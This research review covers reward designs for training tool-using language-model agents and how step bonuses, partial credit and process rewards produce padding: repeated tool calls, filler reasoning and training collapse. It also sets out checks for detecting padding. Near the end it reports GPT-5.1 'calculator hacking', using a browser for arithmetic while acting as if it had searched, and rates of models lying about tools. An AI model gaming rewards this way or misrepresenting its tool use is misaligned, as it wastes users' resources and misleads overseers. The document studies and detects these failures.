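Outcome reward doesn't remove useless tool calls that do no harm. If attempts with and without a tool are equally accurate, GRPO on average favors neither, so tool use stays roughly where the bonus left it. *PRIOR* studies a similar problem in models that learned tool use by imitating examples. Its theoretical analysis distinguishes successful tool use from frequent tool use, and links whether the habit of using tools survives outcome-only training to whether the model calls them when they are useful.

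Even if tool calls do some harm, GRPO can't easily teach the model to answer without them unless some attempts in a group do so, because it learns by comparing attempts within a group. When 95% of attempts use the tool, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one attempt that doesn't. At 99%, only 15% of groups do, and at 100% none do, though GRPO can still reduce the number of calls per attempt. Every attempt came to use the tool in Kim and colleagues' run with a constant bonus, so a trainer should start withdrawing the bonus before this happens.

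Once the bonus is gone, the trainer can test question by question whether the model's habit of calling tools is useful. *ToolVision* (2026) compares how often the model answers each question correctly with and without tools. It does this before reinforcement learning, when no reward yet favours calls, and later rewards tool use only on questions where tools helped. The trainer could repeat the comparison after the bonus ends to see what the model has kept. The habit is left over from the bonus if the model keeps calling tools on all questions, and useful if it keeps calling them where they help but calls them less on the others.

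Comparing accuracy with and without tools can hide the fact that calls help on some questions and hurt on others. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* measures the two effects separately. Call Gain is how much the calls fix answers that the model gets wrong without the tool, and Call Harm is how much they spoil answers it would have got right. Giving Qwen2.5-VL a constant bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool raised both. If a temporary bonus has taught the model when to call the tool, Call Harm should fall after the bonus ends while Call Gain stays high.

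The purpose of a tool call can be a misleading guide to whether the call is needed. SPEAR's developers used another model to classify the purpose of each piece of code, and found that training moved the agent from basic calculation towards finding and verifying solutions. In one of their transcripts, Qwen3 works out the correct answer to an AIME problem, 33, then decides to solve the same equations again with a symbolic maths library to verify the result. Such checks are padding unless they sometimes catch a mistake, and a single transcript can't show whether they do.

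A bonus schedule can succeed even if the model makes fewer calls after the bonus ends. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, temporary encouragement to explore improved accuracy even though the model had almost stopped zooming by the end. The trainer should compare the finished model's accuracy with that of a model trained without the bonus, and test both with their tools removed. If the model trained with the bonus is more accurate and stays just as accurate without its tools, the bonus helped it learn, and the calls it still makes are unnecessary.

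## What happened in training runs that paid for steps

SPEAR's constant bonus made attempts longer until they ran out of room for an answer. Other researchers have rewarded turns, particular actions and length itself, and some of their runs failed in ways that don't follow from the arithmetic of the reward.

### A bonus for every turn

*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about long videos by searching them a few frames at a time. The model starts with a sparse sample of frames. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then takes one action, which is to request frames from a stretch of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give the answer. An invalid action ends the attempt. He and colleagues taught the model this syntax with 2,392 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO,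 using eight attempts per question and a reward of 1 for a right answer. They compared reward designs mainly in small runs on Video-Holmes, a set of questions about short suspense films.

To find out whether they should encourage the model to take more turns, they added the bonus

$$B = \min\big(0.2\,(T-1),\; 0.6\big)$$

where $T$ includes the turn that gives the answer. Each earlier turn therefore earns 0.2, and the third one reaches the cap. A wrong answer after three turns of analysis earns 0.6 and a right answer with none earns 1, so failures still rank below successes. The bonus was large, though. One more turn raised the expected reward unless it lowered the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points, against 5 points under SPEAR's values.

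When He et al. gave the model an unconditional bonus for taking more turns, the average number of turns climbed to a peak above three. It fell abruptly around training step 270, along with the length of the model's responses. They then gave the bonus only for right answers, and the number of turns rose and crashed in the same way, around step 170.

After the collapse, the model no longer reasoned. In the example that He and colleagues print, the space for reasoning contains only a copy of the action, and the model gives a random answer on the next turn. They blame the reward. They say training over many turns is already unstable, because it is hard to tell which turn deserves the credit, and the bonus then taught the model to write just enough valid syntax to get another turn, at the expense of coherent reasoning.

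This explains the rise in turns better than the crash. A model that had learned to exploit the bonus would have kept taking three turns and collected 0.6 whatever it answered. The collapsed model in the example takes one rewarded turn and then guesses. The Video-Holmes questions shown in the paper have six options, so a guess is right about one time in six and this attempt earns about 0.37 on average. Padding may have led to the collapse, but the final behaviour earned less than padding would have, even on the reward that supposedly caused it.

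The cap also makes the timing odd. The published counts leave out the answer, so an average above three means that the typical attempt had already collected the whole bonus. Because the bonus was then nearly the same for every attempt, it had probably lost much of its influence by the time the average peaked. A possible explanation is that GRPO had by then reinforced many poorly reasoned attempts because they had more turns, and that outcome reward alone couldn't repair the damage, but the published curves aren't enough to confirm this.

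He and colleagues also left out GRPO's usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, so there was little to stop the model from drifting further once it began. But they left the penalty out of their final design as well, and that training was stable.

The evidence comes from one model with no repeated seeds, so the 100-step gap between the two crashes may be chance and does not establish that the conditional bonus is more dangerous. Neither the condition nor the cap was enough to keep training stable. However, the bonus that raised Mini-o3's tool use to 100% caused no collapse.

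### Bonuses for particular actions

He and colleagues also tried rewarding single actions instead of turns. The table lists the bonuses they describe, all added to a reward of 1 for a right answer.

| Bonus | Condition | Most it can add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per turn before the answer | None | 0.6 | Turns rose above three, collapse near step 270 |
| 0.2 per turn before the answer | Right answer | 0.6 | Turns rose, collapse near step 170 |
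| 0.2 for looking up a frame number | None | 0.2 | Same lookup repeated, incoherent reasoning |
| 0.2 for requesting frames | None | 0.2 | Many requests in one turn, incoherent reasoning |
| 0.2 for a lookup, nothing for requesting frames | Right answer and consistent actions | 0.2 | Best of the weightings in the small runs |
| 0.5 for a lookup, 0.02 for requesting frames | Right answer and consistent actions | 0.52 | Stable, used for the final model |

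The clearest example of repetition came from the third row, a question about balloons bursting at 0:22. The model looked up the frame number for 0:22, received 527, and sent the same request twice more before answering. Between the calls it wrote circular sentences about needing to understand the question.

He and colleagues gave the bonus once per attempt, so the first lookup earned 0.2 and the two repeats earned nothing. They describe the repeats as an easy way to collect the bonus, but a more likely cause is that GRPO reinforces all three lookups when the attempt scores well, and no term in the reward favours an attempt that stopped after one. This run shows that a model can repeat tool calls even when the bonus rewards only the first.

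The bonus for requesting frames led the model to pack many requests into a single long turn, surrounded by meaningless text about options and choices. He and colleagues say the model was accumulating reward. But under their general formula, the extra requests would again have earned nothing, because the formula only checks whether the action appears in the attempt.

Giving the bonus only for right answers stopped these collapses, but the model still took actions that made no sense. Asked about an event at 0:34, it looked up the frame for that time, got 815, and then requested frames 565 to 645. In another attempt it reasoned that the important moment was near frame 4974 and requested frames 1400 to 1500. If such an attempt happens to end in the right answer, it still earns the bonus.

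To prevent this, He and colleagues wrote a program that checks every attempt during training and stops it if one of three rules fails:

- The model must not repeat an action with exactly the same parameters.
- After looking up a frame number, it must request a stretch of video that contains that frame.
- The frame numbers in its action must agree with those in its reasoning.

An attempt that fails the check loses its whole reward, including the 1 for a right answer. This deters repeated calls much more than withholding the bonus would, because a repeated call is penalized as much as a wrong answer. The check also takes little compute, since it needs no second model to judge whether a call was useful. He and colleagues report that it raised accuracy and made the reasoning easier to follow.

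However, the check only catches contradictions and exact copies. Looking up 0:22 and then 0:23 would pass the first rule, as would requesting frames 100 to 200 and then 100 to 201. An agent whose reasoning and actions agree can still look at a useless part of the video. He and colleagues found that exact repeats became rare once training had settled, so most of the check's later effect probably came from the other two rules.

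They weighted lookups far above frame requests because a lookup always returns a correct fact, whereas the model can request irrelevant frames and still answer correctly from what it has already seen. The second rule then makes the lookup bonus depend on a sensible request afterwards. Under the formula, though, a lookup earns 0.5 whenever the model answers correctly, even if the question mentions no time.

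The final design could add up to 0.52 to an attempt's reward, nearly as much as the turn bonus's 0.6, yet the model's accuracy rose steadily until about step 1,100. The total size of the bonus therefore can't alone explain why the turn bonus failed. What the bonus counted probably mattered more, but other differences between the runs could also have affected the result. The final run used 28,000 training questions from several datasets, half the learning rate of the small runs, and the consistency check. The final model averaged 53.2% on six video benchmarks, 10.4 points above untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That gain reflects all of the training, so it doesn't measure the bonus's contribution.

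### A format reward that suppressed tool use

He and colleagues first set the format reward about as high as the reward for a right answer, and the model quickly stopped using its actions. They explain that the model could safely earn the format reward by answering immediately, even with a guess, while each action risked a formatting error that would reduce the whole reward to zero.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the format reward is 1, the model makes a formatting error on 10% of its action turns, and its answers are always well formed. A direct guess among six options then earns about 1.17 on average. Attempts with three actions finish 73% of the time, so 60% of the finished attempts must be correct to match guessing. Without the format reward, only 23% must be correct. Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 27.8% of Video-Holmes questions correctly, which is enough to make the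 actions worthwhile without the format reward but not with it.

The researchers removed the format reward, since an invalid action already ended the attempt and forfeited the answer reward. Anyone training an agent that is abandoning its tools should check for a large format reward before adding a bonus, because the two would create opposing incentives.

### Partial credit can lengthen attempts too

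Training can also make attempts much longer when the reward includes no bonus for steps. *ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on tasks made of several sub-questions. Each sub-question has a known answer and a small Python tool for finding it. The model also sees irrelevant tools that it has to ignore, and an attempt can last up to 32 turns.

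Let $m$ be the number of sub-tasks in a task, $k$ the number that the agent solves, and $n$ the number of calls it makes. Tian and colleagues compared three rewards. Recall is the share of the sub-tasks that the agent solves, precision is the number it solves per call, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

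The runs used the same starting model, data and training settings and differed only in the reward. With recall alone as the reward, the number of turns rose rapidly, the attempts became very long, and training collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. With F1, the number of turns and training both stayed steady.

The formulas account for the direction of each change. Suppose a call solves one more sub-task with probability $q$. Under recall, the call is worth making whenever $q$ is above zero, because a failed call costs nothing. Under precision, it is worth making only if $q$ is higher than the current precision. An agent that solves one sub-task with its first call has a precision of 1, which no further call can improve, so it does best to stop there. AdaReasoner's average of call scores has the same property. Under F1, the call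 is worth making if

$$q > \frac{k}{m+n}$$

which is half the current reward. The table applies these rules to a task with four sub-tasks.

| Solved | Calls | Recall | Precision | F1 | Chance of success that justifies another call under F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | above 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | above 43% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | above 19% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no call can help |
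| 4 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | no call can help |

Recall gives the same reward for finishing the task in four calls as in twelve, and precision gives the same reward for finishing the task as for stopping after a quarter of it. F1 distinguishes all of these cases, but it penalizes another failed call less when the agent has already wasted some. After three successes in twelve calls, another call raises the expected F1 if it has a 20% chance of success, whereas after three successes in three calls it needs a 43% chance.

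The run with recall alone used a reward that, like an outcome reward, gives credit only for solved sub-tasks. But when an agent can earn partial credit and calls carry no penalty, each extra call is another chance to earn more. Removing the step bonus from such a reward would therefore not stop the number of calls from growing.

Training with the precision reward alone also collapsed, after attempts had become short, which makes it harder to blame long attempts for the collapse under recall. Tian and colleagues suggest that lengthening sequences destabilised training under recall, and that the precision run collapsed because an overcautious agent is brittle on tasks with several steps. They report a single run with each reward.

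The final models, which were trained with F1, improved while taking about the same number of steps. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 48.5% to 58.1% and the larger model's from 52.1% to 64.3%. The smaller model's average number of steps per sub-task went from 3.1 to 3.2, and the larger model's stayed at 3.1.

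F1 requires a list of sub-tasks with answers that a program can check. Tian and colleagues generated theirs automatically, but many real tasks are hard to divide this way.

### Padding without a collapse

When extra calls do no harm, an agent can keep collecting a step bonus and still answer correctly. *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan's final report for Stanford's 2025 course CS224R, shows this with a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. The agent faces invented arithmetic and lookup tasks, and at each step it can think, calculate, retrieve a fact or answer. It is almost always correct when it uses the right tool. Without that tool, it is correct 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the task's difficulty. An attempt with no answer after ten steps counts as wrong.

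Srinivasan trained the agent with PPO under three rewards, each of which gave 1 for a right answer and deducted 0.01 per step. The first had no other terms. The second also deducted 0.05 per tool call. The third added 0.1 for each call to a tool that suited the task and deducted 0.05 for any other call. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
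| Right answers only | 99.7% | 1.32 |
| Charge per call | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| Bonus per suitable call | 98.0% | 8.09 |

A program that always knew which tools a task needed made 1.30 calls per task. The agent with the bonus made more than six times as many, because it received the bonus each time it called a suitable tool, including repeats. Each repeat added a net 0.09 to its reward after the 0.01 deduction. The agent could make at most nine calls before answering, and it made about eight.

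Srinivasan also measured how often each agent made unnecessary calls, and the agent with the bonus had a rate of zero. The measure evidently didn't count repeats of a suitable call, so a trainer who checks only whether the agent is choosing the right kind of tool would find nothing wrong.

This is what the arithmetic of an uncapped bonus predicts, and the results varied little across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.12 calls. But repeated calls are harmless in this environment, whereas with a language model they can fill up the context or distract the agent with misleading results. The experiment therefore shows what an agent does if nothing else goes wrong. FrameThinker shows that a language model can break down before it reaches that behavior.

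Srinivasan also raised the penalty per tool call. At 0.10, the agent stopped using tools on the easy tasks, averaging 0.81 calls per task with 97.5% accuracy. At 1.0, it made no calls and its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

### Filler text under a length reward

Rewarding the length of a model's reasoning creates the same incentive, even without tools. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train small vision models, mainly one with three billion parameters, to answer questions about charts. They wanted the model to identify the chart, write out its data as a table and reason from that. Because this takes some space, the reward gave 1 point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer.

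Some models reached the rewarded length with filler, such as runs of blank lines or the same reasoning step repeated several times. Sinha and colleagues saw this mostly early in training, when a small model that doesn't reliably write out its reasoning is suddenly rewarded for writing much more. They warn that if the trainer does nothing, training can collapse and never recover, even though the filler still earns the length reward. They don't report how many runs this affected.

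The reward still produced filler, even though text beyond 150 tokens earned nothing more. Magnified differences in reward probably weren't the cause, because the advantage formula that Sinha and colleagues give divides by the standard deviation only when it is greater than 1.

The revised length reward gave 0.5 from 100 tokens and the full 1 from 150, so that the model could lengthen its responses gradually. A response with more than five consecutive line breaks earned no length reward. That rule doesn't penalize repeated reasoning steps, so their disappearance would need another explanation. A separate reward for reasoning that resembles a reference solution may have helped, since a response full of repeated steps would resemble it less.

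Unlike SPEAR's decaying bonus, the staged reward requires less at the start, which suits a model that can't yet do what the bonus is meant to encourage.

### Repeated reasoning steps under a process reward

Having a second model score each step, and rewarding the agent according to the score, can fail to prevent padding, as an experiment that predates most work on tool-using agents shows. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B on competition maths problems with PPO. A process reward model, which estimates whether a solution is correct so far, scored the solution after every reasoning step. The training reward combined the sum of these scores with a reward for the right answer.

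Solutions grew longer, with many more steps, and accuracy ended below that of a model trained on right answers alone. One problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The model wrote short generic steps about understanding the pattern and finding the known numbers, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps consisting of an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward for the attempt was 146.42, which takes at least 146 steps unless the weight on the step scores was greater than 1.

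The process reward model scored the worst steps far below the others, but even a score of 0.12 added to the total, so each extra empty step raised the reward. Any reward that adds up non-negative scores has this problem, including one that scores the quality of tool calls. A more accurate scoring model would reduce the gain from padding, but would remove it only if it scored useless steps at exactly zero.

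To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand, appending nonsense steps to some and repeating a step from the middle of others. The process reward ranked the padded versions far above the originals, and subtracting a length penalty didn't fix this. When they repeated the last sentence instead, the padded version again scored higher after enough repeats, whether they subtracted a length penalty or divided by length. A trainer can run this check on any step reward before training, because the check needs only a few good solutions and the reward function.

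Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they call Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_{\text{clip}} = \min(r - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the generic steps in the sequence problem would get no reward, and the three nearly empty steps would lose a total of 1.05 instead of gaining 0.45. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores, so most of the terms cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, and repeating a step doesn't increase the total. Both fixes made training stable in tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

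Clip is stricter than SPEAR's cap because a step's reward under Clip can never be above zero. The equivalent for a tool-using agent would be to give no reward for a valid call and a penalty for a broken one.

That removes the reason to pad, but it also removes the encouragement that a step bonus is meant to provide. If every call risks a deduction, an agent can avoid deductions by not calling its tools. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models trained on maths exploited the reward model by either adding many correct but unnecessary steps or writing extremely few, without getting more answers right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also a survey, lists meaningless repetition and overly short reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking.

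## Recognising padding in training logs and in released models

A reviewer who suspects padding can start with the training logs, then try tests that rerun the model. Useful calls and padding both make attempts longer, so most of these checks need a comparison, usually with the model before training.

### Calls per attempt beside accuracy

The first plot to make shows calls per attempt and held-out accuracy against training step. If calls rise while accuracy stays flat, the extra calls are probably padding. If both rise, the plot can't show whether the calls caused the improvement. A rise in calls also doesn't prove that the bonus caused it, since Zeng and colleagues saw calls triple under outcome reward alone.

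They also estimated the most calls that a correct solution to each problem takes, then averaged these figures. The trained models consistently made more calls than this average, which is stronger evidence of waste than the rise in calls itself.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in tool use. *PRIOR* reports three training runs that started from models with different tool-use habits and ended at about the same accuracy. In one run, the average stayed at about 1.1 calls per attempt that used a tool, while in another it fell from about 2.4 to 1.6. These averages rightly exclude attempts without a tool, because otherwise a model that makes four calls in half its attempts would look the same as one that makes two calls in all of them.

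The length of the text belongs on the same chart, because a model can pad its reasoning as well as its calls. *FaithEyes* (2026), which trains a vision model with a reward for helpful tool calls, plots both. Accuracy rose while calls settled at about one per attempt and response length stayed flat, so the gain didn't come from longer responses. Plotting the share of calls that are valid also helps when the model starts out sending broken ones. *SearchArt* (2026) plotted the number and share of valid calls for different categories of attempt, which revealed a search agent that persistently searched too much.

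### How much of the reward comes from the bonus

When total reward includes a bonus for tool calls, it can rise while accuracy falls, so the log should record each term separately, as FaithEyes does for accuracy, format, consistency and tool use.

If the bonus weight decays, the reviewer should plot the unweighted bonus. Under SPEAR's schedule, ten valid calls at step 150 earn a bonus of 0.15, which is smaller than the bonus for two calls at the start, so the weighted curve can fall while the number of calls grows fivefold.

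The bonus can also have a large influence even when its share of the average reward looks harmless. In the earlier group of eight right answers, half with one call and half with three, the bonus makes up only 17% of the average reward but accounts for all of the difference in reward between attempts. In the evenly split group, it accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward.

The bonus's share of the variance within each group is therefore more informative. If the training code divides by the standard deviation, the reviewer should also count the groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong, where the bonus accounts for all of the variance.

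### Attempts that stop exactly at the cap

If a model is collecting a bonus capped at ten calls, a histogram of calls per attempt, with one bar for each number of calls, should show a spike at ten. The average doesn't reveal this, because a model that makes no calls in half its attempts and ten in the other half averages five.

Smoothing can hide the spike too. *PrimeSeeker* (2026), a paper on training search agents from worked examples, plots smoothed distributions of calls for several datasets. One of them, DeepResearch-9K, has a small cluster near its maximum, which the paper suggests may reflect a limit on tool calls. That cluster did not come from a bonus, and a turn limit can produce the same pattern. In SPEAR's shorter maths runs, for example, the turn limit would have put the spike at eight, below the cap.

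If the trainer lowers the bonus cap from ten steps to six for a short run and the spike in step counts moves to six, the bonus is causing it. If the spike stays at ten, it probably comes from the turn limit or from tasks that need that many steps.

### Repeated calls with identical arguments

Exact repeats are easy to count by comparing each tool call with the earlier ones in the same attempt, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing. The comparison should include the results, as in *CARE-PO*, because a coding agent that reruns the same tests after editing the code is doing useful work. Averages can hide a few attempts with long loops, so PrimeSeeker plots how many attempts contain at least one duplicate, at least two, and so on.

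Released models also repeat tool calls. *MEMTRACK* (2025), which tests agents on workplace tasks across several platforms, reports 20% redundancy. One agent based on GPT-5 listed all unread messages on its 11th call and again on its 23rd. Another fetched the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. Such repeats tended to come after a gap of three or more turns, which suggests that the agent had lost track of a result it already had. The repeated lookups in FrameThinker's training were back-to-back, so the log should record the distance between a call and its repeat to distinguish the two patterns.

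An exact match misses most other waste. The MEMTRACK agents also reread files with overlapping line ranges and fetched 50 messages from a channel, then 100. *Making Every Tool Call Count* avoids this problem by counting calls by their target. If $a_j$ is the number of calls aimed at the $j$-th piece of evidence that a question requires, the number of duplicates is

$$D = \sum_{j} \max(0,\; a_j - 1)$$

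so three differently worded searches for the same fact count as two duplicates. A judge model has to match calls to evidence, which makes this check much more expensive than comparing strings.

CARE-PO shows that much padding is not exact repetition. It examined 221 attempts by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters at GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools. In 82.8% of the attempts, at least one call could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. Across all the attempts, 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

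The most common removable calls added no new information, for example because they confirmed something already settled, and these did the least harm. Repeated calls were rarer but more often accompanied wrong answers, so they are a stronger warning sign. This association doesn't show that repetition causes errors, since a stuck model may repeat itself because it is already failing.

These were the models as released, before CARE-PO's training. If a reviewer found that 68% of a bonus-trained model's calls were removable, they would need the same measurement on the model before that training to judge whether the bonus had increased padding.

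### Attempts that run out of room

The log should separate attempts that gave an answer from those that hit the turn limit or filled the context. A growing share of unfinished attempts is a warning sign, since attempts grew longer in SPEAR's constant-bonus run and ASTRA's partial-credit run before those runs failed.

Accuracy has to be computed over all attempts, including unfinished ones. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts hit the length limit early in training and 60 are right. Later, 30 hit the limit and 50 are right. Accuracy among finished attempts rises from 61% to 71%, while accuracy over all attempts falls from 60% to 50%. Code that masks overlong attempts in training makes it easy to leave them out of the accuracy figure by mistake, because it already treats them as missing.

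A reviewer should also read the ends of some of these attempts. An attempt that ends in a loop of repeated calls is padded, but one that fills the context with long web pages, each read once, may need a larger context. SearchArt addressed over-searching by penalising redundant and unproductive calls instead of masking every overlong attempt.

### Success at several turn budgets

A reviewer can test whether the later turns help by running the same model with smaller turn limits. If it succeeds as often with half the turns, the other half were unnecessary.

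Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* The tasks were FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game; DeepCoder-MT, in which the model submits programs and sees which tests they pass; the Berkeley function-calling test; and InterCode-SQL, in which the model queries a database. The table gives results for the smaller model before and after GRPO training with outcome reward. Each figure is the percentage chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so the success rate of a single attempt is lower.

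| Task and full limit | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 turns | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 turns | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| Function calling, 24 turns | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 turns | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

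Training helped at half the limit and above, but at a quarter of it the trained model was no better than the original. On DeepCoder-MT it was 4.8 points worse, and the eight-billion-parameter model was 11.3 points worse. This isn't because the tasks became impossible, since a program can in principle pass all its tests on the first submission.

In these runs, which had no step bonus, even the last quarter of the turn limit raised the trained model's score by 3.0 to 8.6 points. If a bonus-trained model's score stays flat over that range on similar tasks, the model may be padding.

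A rising success curve does not prove that the model's individual steps are improving, however. Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of the original and trained models in identical situations. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. When they planted a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average quality of single steps fell while overall success rose. The trained model had become better at repairing errors but not at avoiding them, so some of its later turns made up for weaker earlier ones. Those turns are not padding, but a user with a tight budget would still have reason to object to them.

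The result also depends on whether the model knows its limit. Zhu and colleagues stated the limit and the number of turns left before every action. Without that notice, a padding model might still be making filler calls when it reaches the limit, and its success would fall even though the filler contributed nothing. If the test is run both ways and success drops only without the notice, the model could have finished earlier.

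The same idea can be used in training. In BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues kept the outcome reward but set a random turn limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the full limit. An attempt that ran out of turns before succeeding earned nothing, so wasting a turn could mean losing the reward. Averaged over three training methods and both model sizes, success rose by 7.5 points at a quarter of the full limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters, with no loss at the full limit. Zhu and colleagues did not combine random limits with a step bonus, so it is untested whether the limits would reduce padding that earns reward.

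### Forcing an answer before and after each call

None of these checks measures what a single call contributed. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Qwen3-VL-30B, a vision model with six image tools, including a text reader, an object detector and a cropper. The model made 15,782 calls across five benchmarks. Immediately before and after each call, the researchers asked it for its best answer so far, as a single option letter with no explanation, and compared the most probable letter at the two points.

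The calls changed a wrong answer to a right one 11.8% of the time, changed a right answer to a wrong one 9.9% of the time, and did not affect whether the answer was correct the other 78.3% of the time. That is roughly 1,860 answers corrected and 1,560 made wrong, or one net correction for about every 50 calls.

Part of the damage came from false tool results. Liu and colleagues had another model check a sample of results against the images. In 309 cases, the agent was right before it received a wrong result, and in 43 of those (13.9%) it then switched to a wrong answer. This figure is rough because two runs of the checking model disagreed on 35% of the sample.

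A call can be useful even if the answer doesn't change after it, because its value may only appear later. In the bus example, the first crop would probably leave the forced answer as it was, but it leads the model to the sign that it crops in its fourth call. The test would attribute the whole correction to the fourth call and put the first in the same category as the failed crop and the repeated one. The value of several calls can also build up gradually, with no single call changing the answer.

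A call may also make the model more confident in an answer it already prefers. If the probability of the right option rises from 40% to 90%, the most probable letter stays the same, but the model is less likely to abandon it later. Lucky guesses cause another error, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right letter out of four a quarter of the time. If a call then supplies the evidence, it counts as having changed nothing.

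The test can also err in the other direction. Extra text in the context may shift a close choice between answers regardless of its content, and such random shifts would correct some answers and spoil others. A reviewer can estimate this effect by inserting an empty tool result and counting how often the forced answer changes.

Skipping calls and letting the model finish the task gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide, before each call, whether to run it or return a message that it had been skipped. The classifier treated a call as worth running only if similar earlier calls had corrected the answer in a successful attempt. Trained on questions from outside the five benchmarks, it cut the model's calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question, while accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. On average, then, most of the calls were unnecessary, which the forced answers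 alone couldn't show.

With a larger model, the classifier cut calls from 1.34 to 0.20 and average accuracy barely moved. But accuracy fell by 1.4 and 1.2 points on the two sets of high-resolution images, where calls are most likely to matter, so a reviewer should look at each kind of task separately. Breaking the results down by tool is also worthwhile, because a version of the classifier that knew only which tool the model had chosen still halved the calls and raised accuracy to 72.1%. However, its training questions came from the same benchmarks.

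Asking the agent which of its calls are unnecessary is not a reliable way to recognise padding. When Liu and colleagues told the model to report whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy dropped to 60.0%.

The forced-answer test needs questions with a short, checkable answer and access to the model partway through an attempt. Liu and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models and didn't study step bonuses, so 78.3% is not an estimate of how much padding a bonus causes. A trainer can run the test before and after adding a bonus and compare the results. If the bonus raises the number of calls and nearly all the additional ones leave the answer unchanged, the trainer should run the skipping test next.

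### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

A model can misuse a tool without making many calls or repeating any. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and classify it as a new form of reward hacking.

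A single browser call used for arithmetic would pass most of the checks above, because it is valid, stays well under any cap and takes up little context. If the browser returns the right result, the call may even correct the answer, so it isn't necessarily padding. The fault is that the model chose the wrong tool and misrepresented what it did. To find this, a reviewer has to read the logged calls or search for browser queries that consist of arithmetic. A judge of necessity that is given the tool and its input, like the one used earlier against needless searches, might also flag them.

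Williams and colleagues tested whether they could have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. They took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.1 write the next response. They then used other models to find misbehaviour and grade how often it occurred. The search would have found calculator hacking, but this is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the test after the fact.

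Predicting how often it would occur was much harder. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures:

| Behaviour, cases per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Calculator hacking more than tripled, although it was forecast to nearly disappear. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error among the 20 behaviours tracked. GPT-5.2's rate would have been a closer forecast. The same method predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly, so the failure wasn't general.

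Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test setup and the live service. They suspect the software that generated the responses, which differed from ChatGPT's. They also stress that tool use is hard to reproduce when it depends on things outside the conversation. They estimate that their largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold if the setup had matched perfectly. A low rate of tool misuse in a simulated environment is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low after release.

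The rates come from a model that graded each response, and the sample left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Calculator hacking affected 35.2 turns per 100,000, or about one in 2,800, so a test of a few hundred conversations would probably miss it.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can try the same method on public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with newer models writing the last response. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use. The match may be partly luck, because calculator hacking is one of the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, and prediction errors for that group were about 37 times larger than for the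 rest. WildChat conversations are mostly short and involve little tool use.

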